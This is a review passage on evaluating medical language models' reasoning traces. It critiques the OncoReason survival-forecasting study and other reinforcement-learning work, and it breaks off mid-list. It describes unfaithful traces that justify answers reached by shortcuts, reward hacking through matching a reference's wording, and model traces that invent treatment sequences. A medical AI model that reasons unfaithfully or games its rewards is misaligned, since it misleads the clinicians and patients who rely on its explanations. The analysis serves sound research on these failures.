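# Evaluating the Reasoning Traces of Medical Language Models

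## Reasoning traces and the three questions asked of them

A medical language model is a language model used for medical work, such as answering questions about patients, summarising records, suggesting a diagnosis or predicting the course of an illness. The term covers general-purpose models, such as the GPT and LLaMA families, as well as models trained further on medical text. Many of these models now write out step-by-step reasoning before or with their answer. Researchers call this text a reasoning trace, or a trace for short. "Rationale" is a broader term for any explanation that comes with a prediction, whether the model writes it before or after the answer.

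Clinicians have practical reasons to want traces. In *MedCaseReasoning*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) note that informed consent, the standard of care, documentation and billing, and work with colleagues all depend on a doctor being able to give reasons for a decision. Unlike a bare probability of death, a trace also gives a doctor who disagrees with the model something to check, as the review *Critique of impure reason* points out.

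Much research treats the trace as an account of how the model reached its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) classified 1,000 papers on step-by-step reasoning from mid-2024 to mid-2025. In 14 of the 35 medical papers, the central claims would fail if the traces did not reflect the model's computation. Whether they do must be tested empirically, because a good answer or a sensible-looking argument is not enough evidence.

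### How a model comes to write a trace

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. It answers a question by adding one token at a time, and each new token depends on the text so far. An explanation can therefore influence the answer only if the model writes it before the answer. Even then it may not, because the text also includes the patient's record, and the model may in effect base its answer on the record alone, whatever steps it writes in between.

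The easiest way to get a trace is chain-of-thought prompting, asking the model to reason step by step before it answers. Barez and colleagues illustrate it with a right triangle whose short sides measure 5 cm and 12 cm. Asked for the perimeter, a model first calculates the missing third side by adding 25 and 144 to get 169 and taking the square root, which gives 13 cm. It then adds the three sides to get 30 cm. Direct answering would mean asking the model for the perimeter alone. Hemadri, Guruju and colleagues (2025) used a similar prompt in *OncoReason*. They gave models a summary of a cancer patient's record and asked for step-by-step reasoning, a comment on the prognosis, and then a forecast of the patient's status (living or deceased) and survival in months.

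Supervised fine-tuning can teach a model to write reasoning traces. It further trains a language model on inputs paired with desired outputs, adjusting the model's parameters so that it produces outputs of that kind. If those outputs contain traces, the model learns to write similar ones. A larger "teacher model" often supplies the examples because doctors' time is expensive.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score may come from a small network trained to predict how human raters rank several outputs for the same prompt, or from a fixed rule, such as whether the forecast matches what happened to the patient. Hemadri and colleagues used a variant called GRPO, which scores each output against others sampled for the same prompt. Because reinforcement learning rewards whatever the score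 measures, and fine-tuning rewards resemblance to examples, neither pushes the trace towards being a true account of the model's computation unless someone designs the training to do so.

Outsiders cannot always see the whole trace, either. Wu and colleagues could not include OpenAI's o3 in their comparison of traces because the company's interface did not expose the model's full reasoning.

### Exam questions, diagnoses and forecasts

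Researchers study traces on three kinds of task, which differ in what it takes to settle the answer.

*Automating Expert-Level Medical Reasoning Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an exam question about a 62-year-old man who has been in hospital for a week after a stroke when he develops a fever, a cough and signs of pneumonia. The task is to identify the most likely bacterial cause. The correct answer in the key is *Staphylococcus aureus*. Llama-3.3-70B chose *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, although its trace contained two of the three steps that medical experts had written for the question. It recognised that the infection was bacterial and that the man had caught it in hospital, but it did not include which organism is most common in such patients.

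In diagnosis from a case, the model reads a presentation and has to name the illness, usually with no options to choose from. Wu and colleagues give the example of a patient with Wilson disease, an inherited disorder of copper metabolism, who became psychotic after a liver transplant. The doctors who published the case ruled out a recurrence of Wilson disease, then the anti-rejection drug, then other medical conditions and substance use, and diagnosed schizophrenia. The patient already has the illness when the question is asked, so more tests or more argument can in principle settle the diagnosis, even if it is hard to reach or doctors disagree about it.

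Outcome prediction is forecasting what will happen to a patient, such as death, readmission or months of survival, from the record so far. The outcome has not happened yet and depends partly on chance. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient whose five-year risk of death is 0.3. About 30 of 100 people with the same characteristics will die within five years. More data can make the 0.3 more trustworthy without showing whether this patient will be one of them.

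Mrs Lind, an invented patient, is 63 and has lung cancer that has spread to her brain and bones. Her oncologist expects her to live 12 months, the median for patients like her. According to rules of thumb in the article *Voluntary assisted dying*, about 5–10% of patients die within a quarter of the expected time, the middle half live between half and double that time, and 5–10% live more than three times as long. For Mrs Lind, the middle range is 6 to 24 months, so roughly a quarter of such patients are still alive after two years. "She will die within two years" is therefore the best forecast anyone can make, but it will be wrong for about one patient in four even when the reasoning has no fault.

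Doctors' own forecasts are consistent with this. In *Performance of clinician prediction of survival in oncology outpatients with advanced cancer*, eight oncologists forecast the survival of 200 patients. Their forecasts were classed as accurate for 67 patients, too short for 87 and too long for 46. Some of the inaccurate forecasts were presumably errors of judgement and others bad luck, but the counts don't show which were which.

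The same difficulty arises with models. Palacios, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic LLM reasoning in pediatric diabetes outcome prediction from multimodal medical records*, built a system called Cedar that forecasts outcomes for young people with diabetes and cites the chart values behind each forecast. Two specialists read its evidence and reasoning for 63 cases, without seeing its probability or the real outcome, and said which forecast the rationale supported. In 29 of the 31 cases Cedar had got wrong, at least one specialist chose the same wrong forecast. A reader of those rationales therefore had little chance of spotting the bad forecasts, although the specialists saw only what Cedar had cited, and someone with the full chart might have done better. A separate review of Cedar's errors found that it mostly carried a patient's last recorded state forward, so most errors came from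 changes it could not have anticipated.

If doctors withdraw life support after a cardiac arrest, nobody learns whether the patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) found that the patients for whom a forecast matters most are also the ones whose true recovery outcome can no longer be observed. For these patients, the recorded outcome is a poor test of the forecast and an even worse test of the reasoning behind it.

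### Accuracy, expert agreement and faithfulness

Studies of medical traces ask three different things, and a good deal of confusion comes from answering one and reporting another.

- **Accuracy:** is the prediction right?
- **Expert agreement:** does the trace match what clinicians wrote, or would they approve of it?
- **Faithfulness:** does the trace reflect what actually produced the prediction?

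Suppose a model reads Mrs Lind's record and writes that spread to the brain and bones indicates advanced disease, and that progression through two courses of chemotherapy suggests resistance. It concludes that she will die within two years. The prediction is correct, since she dies after 14 months. An oncologist would have given the same reasons. The prediction also depended on those reasons, because the model would have predicted survival if the record had left out the metastases and the failed treatments.

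If the model and the trace stay the same but Mrs Lind lives for 40 months, the forecast is wrong. Nothing else has changed, so it would be a mistake to mark the reasoning down.

In another version, Mrs Lind dies after 14 months and the trace is word for word the same, but the model reached its forecast by a shortcut. It predicted death because her drug list is long, and most patients with long lists in the training records had died. It would still have predicted death if she had no metastases, but would have predicted survival if her drug list had been shorter. The prediction is right and the trace would satisfy an oncologist, but the reasons in the trace did not contribute to the prediction.

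This matters even when the forecast is right, because the next patient may have a long drug list for harmless reasons. The model would again predict death and write a respectable case for it. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) compares this to a medical student who has memorised that elderly patients with sudden confusion usually have delirium. The student does well on multiple-choice exams but fails when the answer depends on a subtle finding in the heart tracing. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) warn that a right answer with spurious reasoning erodes clinicians' trust, and that a wrong answer with a persuasive rationale can mislead patients.

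The reverse is also possible in principle. The model might write that Mrs Lind's drug list is long and that patients with long lists usually die. An oncologist would rate that trace poorly, but it would be faithful and arguably more useful than the polished one, because a doctor who reads it can see the shortcut and discount the forecast.

The first and third versions of Mrs Lind's case have identical text, so no clinician, word-overlap score or grading model can tell them apart by reading. Distinguishing them requires changing the record or the trace and checking whether the prediction changes. In *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models*, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) review scoring methods and likewise conclude that an answer can be complete and correct even though the stated reasoning did not cause it. They attribute part of the problem to the use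 of rubrics that medical schools developed to assess trainees. Those rubrics generally assume that what a person writes is a meaningful account of that person's thinking. This assumption was already somewhat doubtful for trainees, and it is much weaker for a language model.

Faithfulness comes in degrees, and a faithful trace need not record every computation. Barez and colleagues break faithfulness into conditions. Each step should matter, so that replacing it with its opposite would change the answer. The answer should depend on the stated reasoning, rather than on something else that the reasoning disguises. The trace should include every causally important factor. Barez and colleagues also list soundness, meaning correct logic and facts, but concede that it is not strictly required, since a model can reason badly and report its reasoning accurately. In medicine, it seems cleaner to count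 soundness under expert agreement.

Barez and colleagues discuss an objection to using faithfulness as the test, which is that an unfaithful explanation can still be useful. A model might copy a diagnosis from similar cases in its training data and justify it from textbook knowledge, and the doctor could still use the justification to check the diagnosis. They reply that accepting such explanations invites too much trust and can hide systematic errors. The objection also seems stronger for diagnosis than for forecasting, because a doctor can test a proposed diagnosis against the patient today but has no comparable way to check a forecast of death within two years.

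Another view is that on hard problems the model needs its written steps to reach the answer, so the trace is part of the computation. This is plausible for long calculations but less obvious for a forecast from a one-page summary, where a model may need no intermediate steps. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models trained specifically to reason are generally more faithful than others, though not fully so, and warns that findings may conflict because studies use different methods and models.

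### Where the reference rationales come from

A study that measures expert agreement automatically must compare the trace with a reference rationale, so its scores are only as meaningful as that rationale.

Clinicians can write reference reasoning specifically for the evaluation. Zhou and colleagues had ten medical experts agree on step-by-step reasoning for 500 difficult questions. Most of the questions have little to do with forecasting, although prognosis is one of the ten areas covered. A high score against these references means the trace contains the steps a particular group of experts thought necessary. This is the most direct measure of agreement, but it is expensive.

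Using published case reports takes less work, because doctors have already written down their reasoning. Wu and colleagues started with 98,994 reports and used language models to select cases and extract the reasons, which left 14,489 cases. Four physicians checked a random sample of 100. *Quantifying the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Real-world Clinical Cases* (2025) presents a benchmark of 1,453 cases, with reasoning summarised from the reports' discussion sections. Case reports tend to feature rare or complex diseases, and doctors write them knowing how the case turned out. The doctors do not always list every reason they had, so Wu and colleagues count only how many of the published reasons a trace includes and do not penalise it for extra ones.

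The remaining option is to have another model write the references. Zhou and colleagues object that such rationales may contain errors and that nobody has established how well they match expert judgement. A further problem in outcome prediction is that the model can be explaining a result it was given. Hemadri and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1, a general-purpose reasoning model, to write traces for their cancer patients, and they gave it each patient's survival outcome along with the summary.

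For the Mrs Lind who lived 40 months, DeepSeek-R1 would have to explain her survival, perhaps by a late course of immunotherapy. A model that reasoned soundly from the same record to an early death would then score worse than one that happened to emphasize the immunotherapy. Hemadri and colleagues describe these references as "expert-derived", but DeepSeek-R1 wrote them, so a high score shows that a trace resembles what DeepSeek-R1 writes when it is given the outcome.

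## A training experiment on predicting and explaining cancer survival

In OncoReason, published in October 2025, Hemadri and colleagues try to train small language models to write out their reasons before predicting a cancer patient's survival. They compare three ways of training on the same patients. The paper also includes its reward rules and some full outputs, so readers can check several of its claims against its own numbers.

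### The patients and the forecast

The records come from MSK-CHORD, a public dataset covering 24,950 patients at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. *Automated real-world data integration improves cancer outcome prediction* (2024), which introduced the dataset, lists five cancers: non-small-cell lung, breast, colorectal, prostate and pancreatic. Lung cancer is the largest group, with 7,809 patients. The dataset combines structured data on drugs, demographics and tumour genes with facts that software extracted from free text, including 705,241 radiology reports.

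Hemadri and colleagues trained on 80% of the patients and tested on the other 20%, roughly 5,000 people. They turned each record into a short text summary tailored to the type of cancer. For example, they prioritised hormone receptor status and the tumour marker CA15-3 for breast cancer, and smoking history and PD-L1, a protein that helps doctors choose immunotherapy, for lung cancer. The summaries also list tumour sites and treatments, with dates given in days. The model reads this text and has to produce its reasoning, a label of "living" or "deceased", and a survival time in months.

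Zambrano Chaves, Argaw and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators*, used the same dataset and counted survival from the day of tumour sequencing until death or, for patients still alive when their record ended (called "censored"), until that end date. Of the 5,010 patients in their test set, about 45% had died, ranging from 35% for prostate cancer to 67% for pancreatic cancer. The label "living" therefore means alive when the record ended. A patient whose tumour was sequenced one year before that point is more likely to be labelled living than a patient with the same disease whose tumour was sequenced six years before it.

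Censoring also affects the survival forecasts in months. If a patient is alive after 30 months of follow-up and the model forecasts 60, a plain error score counts the forecast as 30 months off, though it may turn out to be right. Zambrano Chaves and colleagues address this by using an estimated time of death for censored patients. Hemadri and colleagues describe no such adjustment. If they made none, their models were trained to predict the length of follow-up for more than half of the patients.

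### Three training regimes

Hemadri and colleagues started from two eight-billion-parameter models: LLaMa3-8B, a general-purpose model, and Med42-8B, which its developers had already adapted to clinical text.

The simplest regime is supervised fine-tuning alone. The model reads a summary and learns to reproduce the recorded status and months without generating any reasoning first. This regime is a baseline for judging what the traces add.

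The next regime adds traces from a teacher model, DeepSeek-R1. They have about six steps on average, covering matters such as stage, age, tumour markers and treatment, and come with a comment on what is uncertain. The student model now learns to write a trace as well as a forecast, and its training minimises a combined loss:

L = L_SFT + λ · D(z, t)

L_SFT is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, which is large when the model gives a low probability to the recorded outcome. D measures how far the student's trace z is from the teacher's trace t, token by token, and λ sets the weight of that distance. A large λ makes training favor imitating DeepSeek-R1's prose over improving the model's forecasts.

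The last regime uses GRPO to further train a model that has already learned from traces. To choose starting examples, Hemadri and colleagues took about 20,000 teacher traces, represented each by LLaMa3's internal activations, and sorted them into 5,000 clusters. They used the trace nearest to the centre of each cluster so that the starting examples would cover many kinds of reasoning. GRPO then made three passes through the data.

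*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO for mathematical problems. If the model writes G outputs for a prompt, with rewards r_1 to r_G, the "advantage" of output i is its reward relative to the group:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Here std is the standard deviation. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and outputs with a negative advantage less likely. Many earlier methods needed a second network, called a critic, to estimate how much reward to expect for a prompt. GRPO uses the group average instead.

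Two limits keep each update small. The first uses the ratio of an output's probability under the updated model to its probability under the model that generated it. Once this ratio has moved 10% in the favoured direction, moving it further brings no extra benefit. The second is a penalty that grows as the model diverges from a fixed reference copy.

The main text of OncoReason gives a shorter version of the objective, in which training minimises the combined loss above minus a multiple of the reward. Under this version, the model keeps imitating the teacher throughout the GRPO stage, so a model trained with GRPO has also had more supervised training than the model it is compared with.

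### Scoring a group of outputs

The reward has four terms, which add up to at most 2.5:

- **Correctness:** 1.0 if the status and the number of months both match the record exactly, and otherwise 0.
- **Integer:** 0.5 if the survival time is a whole number.
- **Strict format:** 0.5 if the output has one pair of tags around the reasoning and another around the answer, exactly as specified.
- **Soft format:** 0.5 if the output follows a looser version of the same layout.

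Suppose that Mrs Lind, the invented patient with lung cancer, died after 14 months, and that the model writes four outputs for her.

| Forecast | Correctness | Integer | Strict format | Soft format | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceased, 14 months | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | +1.41 |
| Deceased, 15 months | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Living, 60 months | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
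| Deceased, "about a year", untidy layout | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.41 |

The mean reward is 1.5. The differences from it are 1, 0, 0 and −1, so the standard deviation is the square root of 2/4, or about 0.71. Dividing each difference by 0.71 gives the advantages in the last column.

A forecast that is one month off receives the same reward as one that gets both the survival status and the number of months badly wrong. The only output that training discourages is "about a year", which is a much better forecast than "60 months".

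The format terms probably added little to training, because the fine-tuned models gave a readable forecast for every test patient even before GRPO. If all four outputs for a patient are well formed and none predicts the exact month, each gets a reward of 1.5, every advantage is zero, and the reward provides no training signal for that patient. If one output predicts the exact month, the rewards are 2.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.5. The correct output gets an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58, whether it missed by one month or by five years.

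*Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for reasoning models, credits this normalisation with keeping the training signal reliable even when rewards are rare. That makes sense in mathematics, where a rare correct answer usually reflects something the model did right. But the exact month of a death is largely a matter of chance, so here the method amplifies the training signal from lucky guesses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation also biases training towards prompts on which nearly all outputs are right or nearly all are wrong. Exact-month forecasting will produce many prompts on which nearly all are wrong.

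None of the four reward terms depends on the content of the reasoning. The format terms check that there are tags around it, and the other two score only the forecast. A trace that described a different patient would earn the full reward if the tags were in place and the forecast was right. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that GRPO also normally gives every token in an output the same advantage. When a forecast gives the right month, training therefore reinforces the whole trace, including any false statements. Only the continued imitation of DeepSeek-R1 constrains the content of the reasoning, although Hemadri and colleagues write that their reward "reinforces consistency and coherence".

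### What each stage added

Hemadri and colleagues compared their models with three biomedical models (Meditron, OpenBio and the original Med42) and with DeepSeek-R1, none of which they had trained on these patients. They report F1 for the living-or-deceased label. F1 combines precision (the share of patients given a label who really belong to it) and recall (the share of patients belonging to it that the model finds), and a perfect score is 1. For the months, they report mean absolute error, the average difference between the predicted and actual number.

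| Model | F1, direct answer | F1, with trace | Error in months, direct answer | Error in months, with trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meditron | 0.50 | 0.42 | 30.36 | 35.38 |
| OpenBio | 0.55 | 0.52 | 28.86 | 30.05 |
| Med42 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 28.90 | 29.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.68 | – | 26.76 | – |
| Med42, fine-tuned | 0.77 | 0.81 | 22.91 | 23.69 |
| Med42, fine-tuned, then GRPO | – | 0.81 | – | 22.30 |
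| LLaMa3, fine-tuned | 0.77 | 0.83 | 24.05 | 24.01 |
| LLaMa3, fine-tuned, then GRPO | – | 0.84 | – | 22.00 |

The largest improvement came from fine-tuning on the outcomes alone, which raised Med42's F1 from 0.62 to 0.77 and cut its average error by six months. Training on traces then raised F1 by another four points for Med42 and six for LLaMa3. GRPO added one point for LLaMa3 and nothing for Med42.

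With about 5,000 test patients, a score near 0.83 has a margin of sampling error of roughly 0.01 either way, so LLaMa3's rise from 0.83 to 0.84 under GRPO could be noise. The rise from 0.77 to 0.83 is too large to be sampling error. However, Hemadri and colleagues used a single random seed, and another training run might have produced a somewhat different gap.

The predictions of survival in months show a different pattern. According to the paper's abstract, chain-of-thought prompting "reduces MAE by 12%" (mean absolute error). The table does not support this. Adding traces reduced LLaMa3's error by 0.2%, from 24.05 to 24.01 months, and increased Med42's by about 3%. It also increased the error of all three biomedical models that had no training on these patients, although the text describes "minor improvements" there. GRPO lowered LLaMa3's error to 22.00 months. Even together, traces and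 GRPO reduced the error by 8.5% for LLaMa3 and under 3% for Med42.

GRPO's two-month reduction for LLaMa3 is probably larger than chance differences between patients would produce. Its cause is less clear, because the reward gives no credit for near misses. The extra supervised training may have helped. A comparison with a model given three more epochs of fine-tuning and no reward would have shown whether it did, but Hemadri and colleagues do not report one.

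GRPO may also have been trained on the test patients, which would make its scores too good. Its settings list "full MSK-CHORD" among the training data. Read literally, that includes the test patients, but it may be shorthand for the full training portion. The same list contains a coefficient for training a critic, which GRPO does not have, so the settings may have been carelessly copied from another method.

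Hemadri and colleagues tested only language models, so their paper has no simple forecast to compare with the average error of 22 months. Data from Zambrano Chaves and colleagues allow a rough comparison. In their test portion, the standard deviation of survival time within each cancer was between 1.7 and 2.2 years, or about 20 to 26 months. A forecaster who gave every patient the average for that cancer would have a root mean squared error (a measure that gives large misses extra weight) equal to that standard deviation. The best OncoReason model had a root mean squared error of 32.40 months.

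A list of five averages would therefore seem to beat the trained model. The comparison may be unfair, because Hemadri and colleagues describe the target as survival "post treatment" and may have measured it from a different point, with a wider spread of survival times. Still, such a baseline is easy to compute, and without one it is hard to know how much the patient's record contributed to the 22-month result.

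Zambrano Chaves and colleagues did include a conventional baseline, a random survival forest, which combines many decision trees and can learn from censored patients. They compared it with GPT-5.6-Sol, which had no training on the task and had to give the probability of survival at 21 points over ten years. For lung cancer in MSK-CHORD, the forest's average error was 2.16 years and the language model's was 2.35. These figures include the adjustment for censoring, so they cannot be compared directly with OncoReason's, but they suggest that the untrained models in OncoReason's table are now a weak standard of comparison. But GPT-5.6-Sol was consistently worse than the forest at ranking patients by risk, which matters if a doctor wants to know which patients are in more danger.

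### Traces written with the outcome known

Besides "expert-derived", Hemadri and colleagues call DeepSeek-R1's traces "expert-curated", but they describe no clinician writing, correcting or approving one.

Hemadri and colleagues did run an automatic check on the traces. It converted each reasoning step and each patient summary into vectors and measured how similar they were, on a scale where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. Steps had an average similarity of 0.537 to the summary and 0.463 to neighbouring steps. The researchers took this as evidence that the traces were well grounded and logically continuous. But this kind of similarity mostly reflects shared subject matter, so a step claiming that a patient never had radiation would probably score well against a summary that lists radiation.

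Two passages indicate that DeepSeek-R1 was given the survival outcomes when it wrote the traces. The main text says that the model received summaries "paired with survival outcomes", and the appendix says that each summary goes to a language model "alongside survival outcome data". Neither passage shows the exact prompt, but the purpose is fairly clear because the appendix describes the result as "interpretable justifications" for predictions.

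There was a practical reason to give DeepSeek-R1 the outcome before it wrote each trace. Its F1 was 0.68 when it forecast the outcomes itself, so many traces written without the answer would have ended in the wrong forecast, and a student trained on them would have learned the mistakes. This score is also evidence against the idea that the student models got their accuracy from the teacher's clinical judgement, since LLaMa3 scored well above the teacher, at 0.77, without any traces. DeepSeek-R1's traces provided a writing style, and reasoning that fitted an outcome it had already been shown.

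Hindsight changes a rationale even when every sentence in it is true, because most records of advanced cancer contain facts that point toward both short and long survival. A writer who knows that the patient died early would read 11 weeks of immunotherapy as a sign that the drug failed, but would credit the same course with holding the disease back if she had lived for years. Someone forecasting her survival would have to say that it could mean either, and give a probability. A writer who already knows the outcome doesn't need to weigh the two readings, so a model trained on these traces learns from many examples in which the evidence all supports one conclusion.

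This also affects how the student learns to forecast. During fine-tuning, it learns to predict each token from the teacher's preceding text, not from its own trace. When it predicts the label, that text includes a trace the teacher wrote with access to the label. If traces for patients who died lean towards death, the easiest way to predict the label is from the way the trace leans, and the student is under less pressure to connect the label to the medical facts.

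For a new patient there is no teacher, so the model has to infer from the summary whether its trace should lean toward survival or death. This may work well, and it might explain why traces improved F1, since training the model to write gloomy traces for patients who will die also trains it to predict who will die. The forecast would then depend on the trace, as faithfulness requires, but perhaps more on its tone than on the particular reasons in it. OncoReason contains no experiment that separates the effect of tone from the effect of the reasons. One way to start would be to train a second model on traces that DeepSeek-R1 wrote without being given the outcome, and compare the two models' forecasts and reasons.

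Other researchers also use later information to improve traces. *OncoCoT*, a dataset on cancer decisions, builds a timeline for each patient and generates questions, reasoning and answers at points where doctors had to choose a test, a diagnosis or a treatment. It then uses later events in the record to re-evaluate and refine the reasoning. This seems reasonable for a diagnosis, because a later biopsy can show that the earlier reasoning was wrong. But survival depends partly on luck, so refining the reasoning behind a survival forecast to fit later events teaches the model to explain luck as though it had been foreseeable.

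### A printed example

The appendix to OncoReason prints one patient's summary along with the outputs of three models. She is a 60-year-old woman with lung adenocarcinoma and a history of smoking. Her tumour sites include the brain, bones and adrenal glands, although her stage is given as 1–3. Treatment was as follows:

- five chemotherapy drugs, with a single date range from day 20 to day 819
- the immunotherapy drug nivolumab, from day 363 to day 440
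- radiation therapy, on day −1135

The trace from the LLaMa3 model trained with GRPO gets several things right. It describes spread to several organs as inconsistent with the listed stage, and its closing comment lists the unknown reasons for changing drugs and the missing biomarker results, both of which a doctor would want to know.

However, its fifth step reads, "Note absence of radiation/investigational therapies," although the summary lists radiation. The trace then treats the supposed absence as a possible sign of limited options or poor general health, and counts it against her. The Med42 model trained with GRPO makes the same mistake, and so does the original Med42, which wasn't trained on these traces. The error therefore doesn't have to come from DeepSeek-R1. The statements may refer only to the present course of treatment, since her radiation took place about three years before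 day zero, but none of the models' outputs states this.

A less obvious problem is the order of her chemotherapy. In the traces from both GRPO-trained models, she starts with cisplatin and etoposide, moves on to carboplatin and pemetrexed, and has gemcitabine later, which is taken as evidence that the disease kept progressing. But the summary doesn't give an order. It lists the five drugs alphabetically, with one date range for all of them. The LLaMa3 trace also puts nivolumab after chemotherapy, although the dates for nivolumab fall in the middle of the chemotherapy range. Five drugs over more than two years do suggest several rounds of treatment, so the conclusion is plausible, but the sequence is invented, and an oncologist reading the trace without the record would have no reason to doubt it.

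One patient can't show how common such errors are. But the reward could not have discouraged them, because correcting them would not have increased it.

The outputs also fit poorly with the reward that Hemadri and colleagues describe. The two GRPO-trained models forecast 27.9 and 33.0 months, although the integer term rewards whole numbers. They put the forecast in "prediction" tags, although the strict format term requires "answer" tags. The prompt specifies a decimal number and "prediction" tags. Either the reward in the code differs from the one in the paper, or the models followed their prompt and earlier training and lost reward for it.

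The LLaMa3 trace forecasts 27.9 months of survival, which is longer than a reader would expect from its closing description of aggressive disease, resistance to several rounds of chemotherapy and a limited response to treatment. That forecast is close to the 2.5-year average that Zambrano Chaves and colleagues found for lung cancer patients in this dataset, a third of whom had stage 1 disease. The original Med42 used milder language about the same woman but forecast 12.4 months.

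A model could reach the longer figure more simply from the treatment dates. If she was still having chemotherapy on day 819, she had survived about 26 months since her first chemotherapy on day 20, or about 27 since day zero. Unless survival is counted from a later date, the summary rules out Med42's 12.4 months and sets a minimum just under LLaMa3's 27.9. A model trained on thousands of such summaries could easily learn that patients survive at least as long as their treatment lasts, and so use the last date to estimate survival. This would leak the outcome into the input, because a doctor making a forecast at the start of treatment would not have that date.

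Day 819 doesn't appear in either GRPO-trained model's trace, but its absence doesn't prove that the date drove the forecast. One could test whether it did by changing only 819 to 300 in the summary and running the model again.

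## Reinforcement learning and what its rewards pay for

The reward in OncoReason scored the forecast and the format of the output, but not the content of the reasoning. Other medical studies use reinforcement learning, usually GRPO, to reward overlap with a reference text, agreement with treatment guidelines, or a high score from a second model trained to grade clinical quality. Depending on the reward, training may improve only a model's accuracy or only how good its traces look.

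### Correct answers in the right layout

In *Fleming-R1*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on medical questions and rewarded only a correct final answer and the required layout. They left out other criteria, including length, to reduce the risk of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task well. On medical benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter model beat much larger models, and the 32-billion-parameter model came close to GPT-4o.

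The reward checks only the answer, although Liu and colleagues present their work as verifiable medical reasoning. The model learned to write traces at an earlier stage, from examples by a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, which was given each question with its correct answer and wrote the steps between them. Knowing the answer in advance probably does less harm here than in a survival forecast, because sound reasoning should lead to the correct answer to an exam question. Even so, benchmark scores can't show whether the trained model's own steps are sound.

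*Med-U1* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar reward to calculations and free-text answers as well as multiple-choice questions. An output scores +1 if its layout is right and −1 if it is wrong. If the layout is right, the output scores another +1 for a correct answer or −1 for an incorrect one. An optional term rewards reasoning close to the length the user requests.

On MedCalc-Bench, a set of medical calculations, the 7-billion-parameter model improved from 22.66% to 57.55%, while ordinary fine-tuning reached 43.34%. On MEDiQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about patient cases, the same model rose from 60.94% to 65.63%, and a 3-billion-parameter version fell from 53.12% to 50.78%. The MEDiQ percentages would fit a test of 128 questions, on which the larger model would have answered six more correctly and the smaller one three fewer.

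There is much less evidence on traces. Zhang and colleagues describe one case in which the calculation depended on the patient's body weight but not on pulse or blood pressure. Several models started with a correct analysis, then revised it and got the answer wrong, while models with further training were steadier. One case can't show how common either pattern is.

### Overlap with a reference answer

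A free-text answer can be right in many wordings, so the reward needs some way to compare it with the reference answer. Zhang and colleagues tried BLEU, a machine-translation score that counts the short runs of words two texts share. It failed on an answer about the ratio of fetal to placental weight at term. The reference was a full sentence ending in "typically about 6:1", and BLEU gave the model's answer, "6:01", a score of 0.01.

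The main problem is the answer's length, rather than its odd typing. BLEU penalizes outputs shorter than the reference. For a one-word output and a 20-word reference, the standard penalty multiplies the score by e^(1−20), or about six billionths, so a bare "6:1" would also have scored almost nothing. A model could raise its reward by imitating the length and phrasing of the reference sentence, although a doctor might well prefer the short answer.

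Zhang and colleagues replaced BLEU with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, and with what they call an exact match score. They tried each alone and then the average of the two, and counted an answer as correct if it passed a threshold. These are the test scores for the 3-billion-parameter model:

| Reward for free-text answers | ROUGE-L | Exact match score |
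|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 17.22 | 52.87 |
| ROUGE-L | 40.32 | 61.46 |
| Exact match | 24.06 | 61.75 |
| Average of both | 39.69 | 69.80 |

ROUGE-L more than doubled when it was part of the reward and rose much less when it was not. The model was evidently learning wording that raises the score, and the table does not show how many more answers were medically correct.

The exact match column is also puzzling because its percentage is higher than the average ROUGE-L in every row. Two identical texts have a ROUGE-L of 100, so the average ROUGE-L can't be lower than the percentage of exact matches. The column must measure something looser, perhaps the share of matching words. These rewards applied only to the answer, not to the trace before it.

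Meng, Tang and colleagues (2026) found a related problem in a study of rationales, *Small Agent Group is the Future of Digital Health*. They compared groups of ten small models, which debate a case and check each other's work, with single models of about 70 billion parameters. They trained the single models in two ways: with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older reinforcement-learning method that GRPO simplifies, and with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of outputs in which one is marked as better.

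Both methods made the single Qwen model more accurate. Its accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, rose from 72.0% to 77.2% with PPO and to 82.4% with DPO. But Meng and colleagues report that its rationales came to share more wording with the references without becoming correspondingly closer in meaning. They measured similarity in wording with BLEU and similarity in meaning with BERTScore, which compares a language model's internal representations of the words in each text.

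Reinforcement learning does not always have this effect. The group of small models scored highest on both measures after GRPO training with a reward that combined correctness, evidence, safety and consistency. That reward may have helped, but the group also looked up medical sources and used several models to check each rationale, so the comparison can't isolate the reward's effect.

### Guideline steps and survival times

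*Towards Precision Therapy in Hepatocellular Carcinoma* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) describes HCC-STAR, a model that ranks treatments and forecasts survival in months for the most common cancer that starts in the liver. The team trained it mainly on data from patients in SEER, a US cancer registry. SEER holds structured fields such as tumour size and stage, so a language model expanded each entry into text resembling a hospital record.

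The reward is the plain sum of five parts:

- **Process:** the share of nine items that the model labels correctly in its output, including liver function, tumour size, spread, and stage under three systems.
- **Format:** an average score for 16 required tags.
- **Treatment:** how high the model ranks the treatments that guidelines support.
- **Survival:** how well the forecast fits the recorded survival.
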